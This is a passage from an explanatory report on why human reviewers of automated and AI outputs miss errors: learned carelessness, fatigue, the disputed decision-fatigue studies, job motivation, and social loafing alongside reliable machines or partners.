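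Students who had experienced missing alarms looked at more readings while no alarm was on, about 19 a minute compared with 14, but they did not verify diagnoses any more thoroughly, and they accepted the wrong diagnosis about as often as the others. In an earlier experiment by the same group, wrong diagnoses in training led people to check diagnoses more, but not to watch the system more closely between alarms. Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should include failures of every function that people will rely on.

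In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who had seen the aid fail early opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. Trust in the aid slowly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses among the students who had seen it fail, but they kept checking as before. Even so, two of these 44 students accepted the aid's second wrong diagnosis, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes from a wider set of studies that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

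People can also check too much. A trainee who sees the aid miss two faults in ten may expect a far higher error rate than the real system has. If the real rate is 0.1%, the extra checks may not be worth the effort.

### Was it a rational strategy?

Parasuraman and Manzey treated the gaps in checking as true complacency and ruled out a rational strategy, because participants had opened fewer readings than the standard required. That standard was to open every reading needed to confirm the diagnosis, which is optimal only if checking takes no time or effort or the possible loss is very large. The experiments therefore compared participants with the maximum rate of checking instead of the optimal rate that Moray and Inagaki had asked for.

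Much of what the students did is what one would expect from people who weigh effort against benefit. In the comparison of aids, they opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while the share of essential readings they opened stayed at about 93%. Manzey and colleagues describe this as a form of optimisation. The students also checked less when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, 93.1% when they needed three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to see how it reacted. Aust and colleagues had found no significant effect of effort among the airline pilots they tested. Students who had seen one function fail sensibly checked that function more.

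Accepting every diagnosis would have worked fairly well in that experiment. The aid was right 18 times out of 19, or 95% of the time, while unaided students got about 91% of their diagnoses right in the same period. Students with an aid reached roughly 98%, because more than half of them caught the one wrong diagnosis. Their checking added only about three percentage points over clicking "confirm" every time.

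Whether those points were worth the effort depends on the consequences of a missed error. After a wrong repair, the student had to diagnose the fault again and control the system by hand for at least another minute. If this took 90 seconds and one diagnosis in 19 was wrong, a check that always caught the error would save an average of just under five seconds per diagnosis. Opening several readings could easily take longer. Checking may therefore not have been worthwhile for a student who wanted to save time, though it would have been for a real crew that depended on the oxygen supply. The experimenters asked the students to behave like that crew, but their real situation was closer to that of someone who only stood to lose time.

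The experiments therefore don't show whether the students who skipped readings were following a rational strategy, since nobody measured how much effort a check took or how serious the students thought a mistake would be. The case against a rational strategy is much stronger for the students who opened the readings but failed to take them in.

### Calling a reviewer careless

Skipping a check can be wrong even when the time saved outweighs the likely harm from missed errors. The experimenters had told the students to verify each diagnosis, so those who didn't disobeyed an instruction. An employment service may likewise have promised job seekers that a person will examine every placement. An adviser who privately decides that errors are too rare to bother with breaks that promise, and the people harmed by missed errors had no say in the decision. If the service wants to accept a few more errors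 to work faster, it should make that decision openly. But if it sets a pace at which nobody could read every file, it has in effect made the decision itself, and it would be unfair to call the adviser careless for keeping up.

When reviewers are free to choose what to check, failing to adjust their checking when the reasons for it change is a better sign of carelessness than checking little. In the example with a 0.1% error rate, skipping checks is reasonable while an error costs $500. If the same system starts handling decisions where an error costs $5,000, the average check saves $4 and is worth its $2 cost again. A reviewer who had good reasons for skipping would then start checking again, while one with learned carelessness would probably keep skipping because nothing bad has happened yet.

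It is harder to judge a reviewer who looks at a reading but does not take it in. "Careless" seems too harsh for someone who opened every reading as instructed and sincerely believed that the nitrogen flow was normal. A supervisor would also have had trouble spotting the problem in advance. In the comparison of aids, while the aid was still right, the students who later accepted the wrong diagnosis spent as much time on each reading as the other students did.

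## Exhaustion: tiredness, monotony and the disputed idea of decision fatigue

A reviewer who opens a reading without taking it in may simply be tired. Exhaustion can come from a sleepless night, a demanding morning, a dull afternoon or a year of stress, and approving outputs can produce only some of these kinds of exhaustion.

### Four kinds of exhaustion

Sleepiness, the pressure to fall asleep, depends on how long a person has been awake and on the time of day, and it usually peaks in the early hours of the morning. Approving outputs doesn't cause it. An adviser who slept for four hours is sleepy before opening the first file, but a dull queue makes the sleepiness harder to resist.

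Mental fatigue comes from prolonged effort. After three hours of following an AI agent's plan and judging each step, a person may find the next step harder to judge even though they are still wide awake.

Passive fatigue comes from the monotony of watching a process that rarely needs intervention. Paula Desmond and Peter Hancock distinguished it from active fatigue, which builds up when a task demands constant adjustments, such as steering along a winding road. Researchers on automated driving worry that cars that steer themselves replace drivers' active fatigue with passive fatigue. An adviser whose algorithm is right 97 times in 100 is in a similar position to those drivers. Passive fatigue is hard to separate from loss of motivation. The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire, which fatigue researchers use, treats energy, motivation and concentration as parts of a single factor, task engagement.

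Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) describes burnout as chronic workplace stress that leads to exhaustion, negative feelings about work and lower effectiveness. Burnout develops over months, so a single shift can't produce it, though a year of shifts might contribute. Rogelberg's *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (2026) reports that Berkeley researchers studied a 200-person American technology firm for eight months and found that AI tools could increase employees' workload and that more burnout followed.

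A shift spent approving decisions could therefore cause mental fatigue if the decisions are difficult, and passive fatigue if they are easy and nearly all correct. Working at night would also make the person sleepy.

Tiredness could reduce the value of a check by slowing the reviewer down or by making them miss more errors. In the earlier example with a $500 loss, a check broke even at an error rate of 0.5%, which is *k* / (*c* × *L*). That rate rises to 1% if a tired reviewer takes twice as long per check, which doubles *k*, or works at the usual speed but catches only half as many errors, which cuts *c* from 80% to 40%. If 0.8% of outputs were wrong, checking would be worthwhile for a rested reviewer but not for a tired one, which would be a reason to have a rested colleague take over.

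### Three explanations of the vigilance decrement

Psychologists broadly agree that the vigilance decrement occurs, but they disagree about its cause.

According to resource theory, attention draws on a limited supply of mental resources, and monitoring uses them up faster than they recover. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews defended the theory in their 2008 article "Vigilance requires hard mental work and is stressful". If the theory is right, a reviewer whose resources have run low misses errors despite trying as hard as before.

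Underload theory assumes the opposite, that monitoring demands too little to hold a person's attention. Their thoughts drift to dinner or the weekend. Psychologists call this mind wandering.

A newer hypothesis is that the feeling of mental effort reflects opportunity cost, the value of whatever else a person could be doing with the same mental capacity (summarised in Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*). On this account, the alternatives become more attractive as a shift goes on, and the reviewer puts less effort into the queue. The reviewer can still check but is less willing to, so part of what people call exhaustion would be a loss of motivation.

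The explanations lead to different predictions for an approval queue.

| Explanation | Where checking should decline fastest | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Difficult items that arrive quickly | Rest |
| Underload and mind wandering | Easy, uniform items that are nearly all correct | Harder or more varied items, or more frequent errors |
| Rising opportunity cost | Any queue, if the reviewer has something more rewarding to do | Higher stakes or a bonus, even without rest |

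A decline over the afternoon fits all three explanations, so an organisation that finds one still doesn't know which remedy to try. Even if a bonus reversed the decline, that might not show which explanation is right, because a defender of resource theory could say that the reviewer had kept some of the resource in reserve.

### Mind wandering during automated tasks

Airline and military accidents have made mind wandering a serious topic in aviation research. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, review an experiment by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler in which pilots flew the approach to an airport in a simulator. The pilots' minds wandered more when the automation did more of the work and they did not have to interact with the system. They tended to think about unrelated matters instead of using the free time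 to plan the rest of the flight. Gouraud and colleagues argue that theories of vigilance as hard, stressful work do not explain this. They also cite studies in which people understood less of a text when their minds wandered, which is worrying for anyone who has to read files.

The same team then ran an experiment that resembled an approval queue. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018), 16 volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory watched an autopilot steer a drone around obstacles. They had to click one button to acknowledge each avoidance manoeuvre and each return to course, and another to change altitude if the autopilot was about to cause a collision. Each person did two sessions of about 50 minutes, on separate days. In one session the autopilot chose the wrong side for 5 of 67 groups of obstacles, and in the other for 27. About every two minutes,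 a question appeared on a second screen about what the person had been thinking.

In the first ten minutes, people reported thoughts unrelated to the task 30% of the time. The figure rose in every later ten-minute block and reached 47% in the last. When their minds had wandered, their pupils were smaller, they blinked more often, and they rated the task as less demanding.

The participants nevertheless acknowledged 98% to 99% of the autopilot's actions in time. A log of their clicks would have made them look attentive in both sessions, although their minds were wandering more than a third of the time. They also caught about 87% of the errors when there were 27 and 92% when there were 5. But they had a warning that most reviewers don't get. An orange circle appeared around the obstacle when the drone came too close, so they could catch an error without working out the route themselves.

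The error rate had no significant effect on unrelated thoughts, although people trusted the unreliable autopilot less. This counts against learned carelessness. Someone who drifts off because nothing has gone wrong should do so less when the autopilot fails in 40% of cases. The results only partly support underload theory, because people rated the unreliable autopilot as slightly more demanding but it didn't hold their attention better. The rise in unrelated thoughts over time would also fit a growing opportunity cost. But with 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of reliability. Gouraud and colleagues add that complacency may take longer than a single session to develop, particularly since their participants were novices.

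### Tired operators who checked more

*Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, by Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, describes a 2009 finding by Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch that tired operators tended to compensate by looking at more information. This suggests that exhaustion and learned carelessness are separate processes, since tired people should check less if they were the same.

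The Berlin group studied sleep loss with the same simulated life-support system it used in its other experiments. Thirty-two engineering students each did one session during the day and one between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. In each session, an automated aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults. Near the end of the second session, which was the day session for half the students and the night session for the other half, the aid misdiagnosed one more fault.

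| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Average sleepiness, from 1 (wide awake) to 7 (almost asleep) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Time before sending a repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Share of necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Besides taking longer, the students opened more of the readings they needed, and fewer accepted the wrong diagnosis. The extra time alone would prove little, because sleepy people are slower at most things.

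The researchers explained this with Robert Hockey's theory of compensatory control, which holds that tired people protect their most important goal and let lesser ones slip. Tiredness did harm the students, though it did not make them check less. They rated their effort higher at night and responded more slowly to an icon in a secondary task. Those whose aid normally carried out the repairs also had more trouble at night when they had to work without it.

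The rested students showed the pattern predicted by the theory of learned carelessness. In the day session, the seven who accepted the wrong diagnosis had checked less and less as the session went on, and opened only 61.5% of the necessary readings for the critical fault. The students tested at night kept checking at a high rate throughout, although they had seen the same number of correct diagnoses. A run of correct diagnoses can therefore make an alert person check less, while a sleepy person, who perhaps doesn't trust themselves, keeps checking. This is strong evidence against treating learned carelessness and tiredness as one process, though each group had only 16 people.

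The study doesn't show that tired reviewers are safe. The students were paid to stay up for one unusual night and knew they were sleepy. Someone on a sixth consecutive night shift may no longer make the extra effort. Sleep loss also differs from the passive fatigue that comes from working through a dull queue, which people may not notice in themselves.

Clegg and colleagues separated the effect of time of day from that of lost sleep by testing some people at 5 a.m. and others at 5 p.m., without keeping anyone up all night. Among the 49 participants with usable results on the life-support simulation, the morning group checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often. When the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis, the morning group took more steps to examine it than they had for a correct one, while the afternoon group took the same number. But the morning group didn't repair the fault more accurately.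 Across both groups, 17% of repairs were correct after that first wrong diagnosis, compared with 89% when the aid had been right.

In a second task, people had to steer, manage fuel and listen to radio messages while watching for a red light. They detected 85% of the red lights in the afternoon and 64% in the early morning, and the drop occurred only when steering was difficult. Participants in related work rated this kind of monitoring as boring and unimportant. An earlier meta-analysis by some of the same researchers likewise found that sleep loss harmed complex tasks less than simple ones that depend on vigilance and reaction time. A sleepy reviewer may therefore cope better with a difficult file than with a long run of easy ones, especially if approvals are only a side task.

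### Decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions is tiring in itself and makes later decisions worse. If that is right, reviewers are at risk, because every approval is a decision. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* traces the idea to Roy Baumeister's strength model of self-control, in which each decision draws on a finite mental resource. Psychologists call the resulting loss of self-control ego depletion.

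Most of the evidence comes from records of how people's decisions change during the working day. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them from healthcare and 5 from finance. One article analysed 605,835 company earnings forecasts and found that analysts who issued many forecasts in a day became less accurate. Primary care physicians prescribed antibiotics more often as their shifts went on, perhaps because a prescription is an easy way to end an appointment.

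The best-known example is a study of Israeli parole boards that Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published in 2011. According to Columbia Business School's *How Extraneous Factors Impact Judicial Decisionmaking* (2011), they examined more than 1,000 decisions by eight experienced judges over 50 days. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. At the start of a session, the judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers interpreted this as tired judges falling back on the easy answer, which is to leave the prisoner where they are.

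This reading depends on the cases arriving in random order, but Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that they did not. They interviewed three attorneys, a parole judge and five officials, and learned that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Within a session, prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. They made up about a third of the cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. The order could therefore produce a decline even if the judges never tired. But a fall from 35% to 15% is much smaller than one from 65% to nearly zero, so representation alone doesn't explain the whole decline.

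Glöckner, in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to test another explanation. As Collins explains in *The “effect is too large” heuristic*, Glöckner assumed that favourable rulings take longer and that judges take their break early if the next case looks too long for the remaining time. The last cases before a break are then mostly quick refusals. Without any fatigue, the simulation produced a decline in favourable rulings about as large as the real one.

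Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, objected that the effect, at about two standard deviations, was too big. If hunger impaired people that much, everyone would already know, and schools would not teach and surgeons would not operate before lunch. This objection doesn't show what the real cause is, but it is a good reason to look for one outside the judges' minds. The study has remained influential despite such doubts. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, criticises legal writers who use the doubtful "hungry judge" effect to argue for automated decision aids.

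Laboratory support for ego depletion, the underlying theory, has also weakened. In 2016, 23 laboratories tried to reproduce the effect using a shared procedure and more than 2,000 participants in total, and found an effect close to zero. A second large replication, published in 2021, also found very little effect. These experiments used short tasks, so they don't rule out an effect from a full working day.

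### The Swedish telephone nurses

Andersson and colleagues looked for decision fatigue over a full working day in records from 1177, Sweden's telephone medical advice service. Nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone on a five-point scale. The researchers argued that most earlier studies had left too much room for interpretation, since almost any change over a day can be interpreted as fatigue afterwards. A tired nurse might end calls sooner to save effort, or take longer because thinking has become slower. They therefore fixed their predictions and analysis before seeing the data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses.

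They predicted that tired nurses would more often give their own most common rating for that type of complaint, and would rate calls as more urgent to be on the safe side. Emil Persson, a member of the team, had earlier estimated that orthopaedic surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and 20% of the last. The new study was large enough to detect an effect half that size.

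One comparison was between nurses working in the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. The morning nurses had been at work for an average of 6.5 hours and had handled about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and 4 calls for the afternoon nurses. Calls reached both groups in an essentially random order, so the callers should have been similar. The other comparison was between busy runs of calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes.

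Neither comparison supported decision fatigue. The odds that a nurse gave their usual rating were 7% higher on the morning shift, a difference that could easily be chance. They were 9% lower before a break, the opposite of the prediction. Differences in urgency were tiny. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. The more likely reason for this rise is that different people call at night, when local clinics are closed, though it could easily be mistaken for an effect of tiredness. An organisation that finds more approvals late in the day should likewise check whether different items arrive then.

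The study is good evidence that making a few dozen demanding decisions does not by itself change how people decide. The researchers measured which ratings the nurses gave, but not whether those ratings were correct or how tired the nurses felt. The nurses had software to guide them and took about 21 calls in a typical shift, each with a different person. A reviewer who approves several hundred nearly identical outputs has a much more monotonous job, and Andersson and colleagues do not rule out that boredom or lack of motivation could matter.

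### "Brain fry" among people who supervise AI

In March 2026, researchers at Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside introduced the term "brain fry" for the tiredness of AI users. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) describes a survey of 1,488 American workers at large companies. According to Axios, 14% of the AI users said they had experienced mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools more than their minds could handle. They described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches.

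Supervision was the most tiring part. Rogelberg reports that workers whose AI tasks needed a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting generated text, expended 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People with brain fry reported 33% more decision fatigue, according to Allwork.Space's *Heavy AI Use Is Causing “Brain Fry” Among Workers, Study Finds* (2026).

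The survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. Respondents answered only once, and those with demanding jobs may both supervise more AI and be more tired. The question also names the cause of the fatigue, so respondents had to work out whether their tiredness came from AI or from something else, such as a deadline. It covers whether they had *ever* felt this way, so one bad afternoon counts the same as a daily problem. It also combines use, interaction and oversight, although a person who writes with a chatbot all day isn't reviewing in the same sense as an adviser. Some respondents said they made more small mistakes, but nobody measured whether they missed more of the AI's errors.

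Brain fry also seems to differ from the exhaustion a dull queue would cause. Isarta's *Brain Fry* quotes an engineer who kept switching between AI tools and double-checking everything until it felt like having a dozen browser tabs open in their head. The engineer was mentally tired from having too much to do, but was still checking. Rates of brain fry ranged from 6% in legal roles to 26% in marketing. If careful reading were the main cause, one might expect lawyers to report more of it, though the size of these subgroups is unclear.

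The researchers also distinguish brain fry from burnout. AI use did not appear to predict more burnout, and workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks seemed to have less. The Berkeley study, however, found more burnout at the technology firm, where people had taken on extra work. Both results could be true, since a tool that removes dull work may relieve people until their employer fills the free time with more outputs to review.

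### Breaks and rotation

Gabriella Rosen Kellerman, who co-wrote the survey, says in Isarta that brain fry goes away when people take a break. That is plausible for mental fatigue, but it is a survey observation, not a test of breaks. The recovery after meals in the parole study once looked like dramatic evidence for breaks, but it may have come from the new cases if the board started on a new prison after each meal.

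The most careful comparison is of Swedish nurses, whose ratings hardly differed before and after a break. The nurses may still have needed their breaks. They normally had half an hour for lunch and one or two 15-minute pauses, so they may never have become tired enough for a break to affect their ratings. The researchers also had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, and nurses may have spent some of those gaps on paperwork.

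Rotation moves a reviewer to different work instead of letting them rest. According to resource theory, this should help only if the new task is easier or draws on different abilities. If the problem is underload, a harder task could help more than rest. An experiment comparing rest with rotation in an approval queue would therefore be useful to employers and provide evidence on the theoretical dispute.

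Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation for people who oversee AI agents, along with training to recognise the signs of fatigue, and the EDPS includes rotation in its checklist. Both recommendations are reasonable, but neither is backed by a trial showing that reviewers catch more errors. The closest evidence is from the monitoring experiments in which operators became less complacent after periodically doing the automated task by hand. An employment service could copy this by having advisers place some job seekers without seeing the algorithm's choice. Any benefit might come from maintaining advisers' skills and checking habits rather than from relieving fatigue.

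Rotation also has a drawback when the work depends on context. An adviser can hand over the next file without much loss, but someone who takes over approvals for an AI agent halfway through a task has to learn what the agent has done and what its plan is. Swapping approvers every half hour could keep them rested but leave them poorly informed.

The Berkeley researchers suggest grouping work with AI tools into one block of the day and pausing before a demanding decision. This may suit a marketing manager who is tired of switching between tools. But someone who approves outputs would then do the same task for longer without interruption, which is when the vigilance decrement occurs.

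## Loss of motivation: being able to check but no longer willing

A break will do little for a reviewer who is well rested but no longer sees the point of checking. An adviser who has lost motivation may never open a job seeker's notes, or may stop reading after two lines, despite having the time, knowledge and energy to read them in full. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, this adviser lacks fitting intentions.

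Suppose an employment service offers advisers €20 for every wrong placement they find. An adviser who only lacks motivation could start catching errors the same morning. An adviser who has been awake for 20 hours may want the money just as much and still lose track of the details in a long file. A case the adviser cares about, such as a parent about to lose a training place, should have the same effect as the bonus.

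Exhaustion and loss of motivation differ in degree, since tired people can make an extra effort for a while, as the sleep-deprived students in Berlin did for a whole session. The two states also overlap if rising opportunity cost explains part of the vigilance decrement.

### Jobs that consist only of approvals

In the 1970s, the American psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham proposed that five characteristics of a job determine how much it motivates people:

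- *Skill variety* is the range of skills the work uses.
- *Task identity* is the extent to which a person completes a whole piece of work from start to finish.
- *Task significance* is how much the work affects other people.
- *Autonomy* is the person's freedom to decide when and how to do the work.
- *Feedback* is how clearly the work shows the person how well they did it.

In their theory, the first three make work feel meaningful, autonomy makes people feel responsible for the result, and feedback lets them know what the result was. Workers rate each characteristic from 1 to 7, and a formula combines the ratings into a "motivating potential score" between 1 and 343:

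(variety + identity + significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

The ratings below are invented. One adviser only approves the algorithm's placements, while the other interviews job seekers and places them. Both jobs affect the same people's lives, so they have the same rating for significance.

| | Only approves placements | Interviews and places job seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 2 | 5 |
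| Task identity | 2 | 5 |
| Task significance | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 5 |
| Feedback | 2 | 4 |
| Score by the formula | 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 | 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 |
| Simple sum of the ratings | 13 | 24 |

Because the formula multiplies by autonomy and feedback, high ratings elsewhere can't make up for a very low rating on either. Reminding the first adviser how much placements matter might raise significance from 5 to 7, but the score would only rise from 12 to about 15. Telling the adviser which approvals turned out to be wrong might raise feedback from 2 to 4, which would double the score to 24.

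Later research has supported the five characteristics better than the formula. In 1987, Yitzhak Fried and Gerald Ferris pooled earlier studies and found that adding the ratings predicted people's responses to their jobs at least as well as multiplying them. One likely reason is that multiplication magnifies errors in the ratings. The scale also has no true zero, so a job rated 4 for autonomy doesn't necessarily have twice the autonomy of one rated 2.

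The choice between the formula and simple addition matters to a manager who can improve only one thing. Under the formula, two extra points for feedback add 12 to the approval-only job's score and 50 to the other's, so feedback helps most in jobs that are already good. Under simple addition, it helps both equally, which is more encouraging for people who spend their day approving. Fried and Ferris also found that the characteristics were more strongly linked to how people felt about their work than to how well they did it. A more interesting review job might therefore make reviewers happier without helping them catch more errors.

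### Twelve people checking an AI grader

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports on four workshops in which twelve people with grading experience in computer science or psychology oversaw an AI model's grading instead of doing the grading themselves. They had 20 minutes to find the model's mistakes in 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university regulations required a human to check the marks.

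Most participants started by re-marking every answer and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and realised they couldn't get through all the answers. Some described feeling useless, lazy, bored or tired. Tiredness after 20 minutes of marking is probably closer to boredom than to exhaustion.

How people felt depended partly on the goal they chose. One participant focused on answers with full marks, which seemed the most efficient way to find errors, but felt bad about only taking points away from students. Another member of the same group looked for students who might fail because the AI had been too strict, and had a more positive experience. A participant in another group wanted to start with the answers the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most". Choosing a different goal can therefore make a reviewer's work more meaningful without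 any change to the system or the queue.

However, a motivating goal may lead people to leave some errors unchecked. A grader who looks only for marks that are too harsh will miss undeserved points. Participants also talked about choosing the tests that were easiest or most fun to check. This would keep them cheerful, but they could miss the worst mistakes.

The workshops also complicate Hackman and Oldham's view of autonomy. Participants could check the answers however they liked, but they were unsure what their role was and which errors they were responsible for. The researchers concluded that freedom to choose how to work is not enough to make work meaningful if the role is unclear. When the groups designed their own interfaces on paper, some deliberately gave up freedom by leaving out the "accept" button for individual tests, because it tempted them to regrade everything. One group added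 a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd or funny answers with other tutors, which a member said would be extremely motivating.

All of this comes from what twelve people said and drew in workshops, which did not test whether the new designs would help anyone catch more errors. The participants still cared about the job, and some felt so responsible for it that they would have finished it in their free time.

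### Leaving the work to a capable partner

A reviewer with an interesting job may still put in less effort if someone else seems to have done the work. Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Steven Karau and Kipling Williams argued in 1993 that people work hard in a group only to the extent that they expect their own effort to help produce a result they value. Loafing increases when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the task seems unimportant, when a partner performs well, and when the partner's work duplicates one's own. The last two conditions apply to a person reviewing the output of a reliable AI system, because the system performs well and the review repeats its work.

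The clearest evidence comes from people who shared a monitoring task. In 2007, Domeinski, Wagner, Schoebel and Manzey compared people who believed they were monitoring an automated process alone with people who believed a crewmate was monitoring it too. As Cymek, Jahn and Manzey report in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, the second group checked significantly less and were more likely to miss failures.

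Cymek, Jahn and Manzey then ran a similar experiment with 36 people in a simulated chemical plant. Over about 48 minutes, the automation gave 144 diagnoses. Participants could verify each one by clicking on two readings, while doing two other tasks. People working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, compared with 85 for those who thought they had a partner.

The automation never made a mistake in either group. Over time, checking fell slightly among people with a partner and rose slightly among those working alone. If a history without errors were enough to make people careless, checking should have fallen in both groups, so the difference suggests that sharing the task had an effect of its own.

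Adding a second person did not significantly increase the number of diagnoses checked. Pairs checked an average of 125 of the 144 diagnoses between them, while a person working alone skipped about 22%. If two people had each been as thorough as a lone worker and had worked independently, both would have skipped the same diagnosis only about 5% of the time, and they would have checked about 137 between them. Organisations that add a second reviewer for safety may therefore get less than they expect. Article 14 of the AI Act relies on this safeguard for certain biometric identification systems, requiring at least two people to verify each match separately.

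In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the human partner with a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except for a small window that the students moved with the mouse, so the computer recorded where they looked. One group worked alone. The other group believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and saw red marks around the defects it had found. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 pictures but missed five of the 24 defects in the last 80.

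Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while students working with the robot found 3.3. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how much of each picture they uncovered, how long they searched, or how much effort and responsibility they reported. The researchers suspect that students with the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed, much like the Berlin students who opened the right readings but didn't take them in.

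It is doubtful that this was a loss of motivation. The students working alone had been finding defects all along, in about a quarter of the pictures, so they had practice and reason to expect more. The other students had searched 240 pictures in which the robot had missed nothing. They could have missed the later defects because of learned carelessness, or because people often overlook things they rarely see. To isolate the effect of having a partner, a study would need people working alone on boards with equally few unmarked defects. The evidence for a difference is also modest and would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test.

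Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* suggests that motivation falls much more on long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. This is plausible, because people in a laboratory know they are being watched. The researchers say they still need to test it with skilled workers in real workplaces.

People who check less also don't necessarily report being less motivated. In the chemical plant experiment, the two groups gave similar ratings of their motivation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes 80 students who flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid that announced most events. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these, while students without it missed an average of 0.2. The two groups reported trying equally hard.

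Perhaps people don't notice that they have become less willing to check, or don't like to admit it. But they may also have shifted their effort elsewhere. In the chemical plant, a person with a partner could put more work into the two tasks that only they were responsible for, which would be a sensible way to divide their attention.

The partner's ability also seems to matter. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier studies found no loafing when the partner was only moderately reliable, and that a poor partner can lead people to work harder.

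### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a worse AI system would make people work harder. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants for a software job to interview, based only on their mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters either worked alone or had advice from an AI tool that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and those with the tool knew how accurate it was. Recruiters earned an average of $40 for the hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

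The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each decision. The results below cover the other 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | Nearly perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
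| AI advice followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Dell'Acqua interprets the results as evidence that people stop making an effort when AI is too good. In his mathematical model, which resembles the cost-benefit rule for checking, a recruiter makes the effort to judge an applicant only if the AI leaves enough doubt. A more accurate AI leaves doubt less often, so the recruiter passes on more of its remaining mistakes, and decisions can get worse overall. The simplest form of the model assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort is always right, but the recruiters without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

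The difference in time is the strongest result, but recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. The difference therefore arose because the worse tool slowed recruiters down, not because the better one made them hurry. The difference of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the worse tool did better on a second measure, which also took account of their confidence, but this result was only borderline significant.

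Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% tool would have done about ten percentage points better alone than with the recruiters using it. In this task, an employer would have had little reason to want them to think harder. He also notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. Recruiters with the better tool read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read "well" and "some". The wording may have affected them more than the numbers did.

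It is therefore hard to call this a loss of motivation. A recruiter who is right 72% of the time when working alone has a good reason to defer to a tool that is right 85% of the time. An unmotivated recruiter would defer even when they could spot a mistake by reading further. The experiment also can't show whether money would have changed the recruiters' behaviour, because they were all offered the same bonus.

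### After AI has done the interesting part

Some people may lose interest because AI has taken over the part of the work they enjoyed. Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and three colleagues studied this in four experiments with more than 3,500 participants, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. They measured intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something because it is interesting in itself.

*AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes an experiment in which some participants did one task with ChatGPT and then a different one without it, while others did both without it. The tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a performance review. In *Research*, a magazine article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, the researchers report that when people who had used ChatGPT moved on to the second task, their intrinsic motivation was on average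 11% lower and their boredom 20% higher. Motivation and boredom stayed about the same among those who worked without it throughout.

Braun attributes the drop in motivation to workers feeling disconnected from tasks they don't fully control. But the researchers found that people regained their sense of control when they went back to working alone, which was also when they felt less motivated. A lack of control during the second task therefore can't explain the drop. The contrast between the tasks is a more likely cause, since writing an email from scratch may seem tedious after ChatGPT has written one for you.

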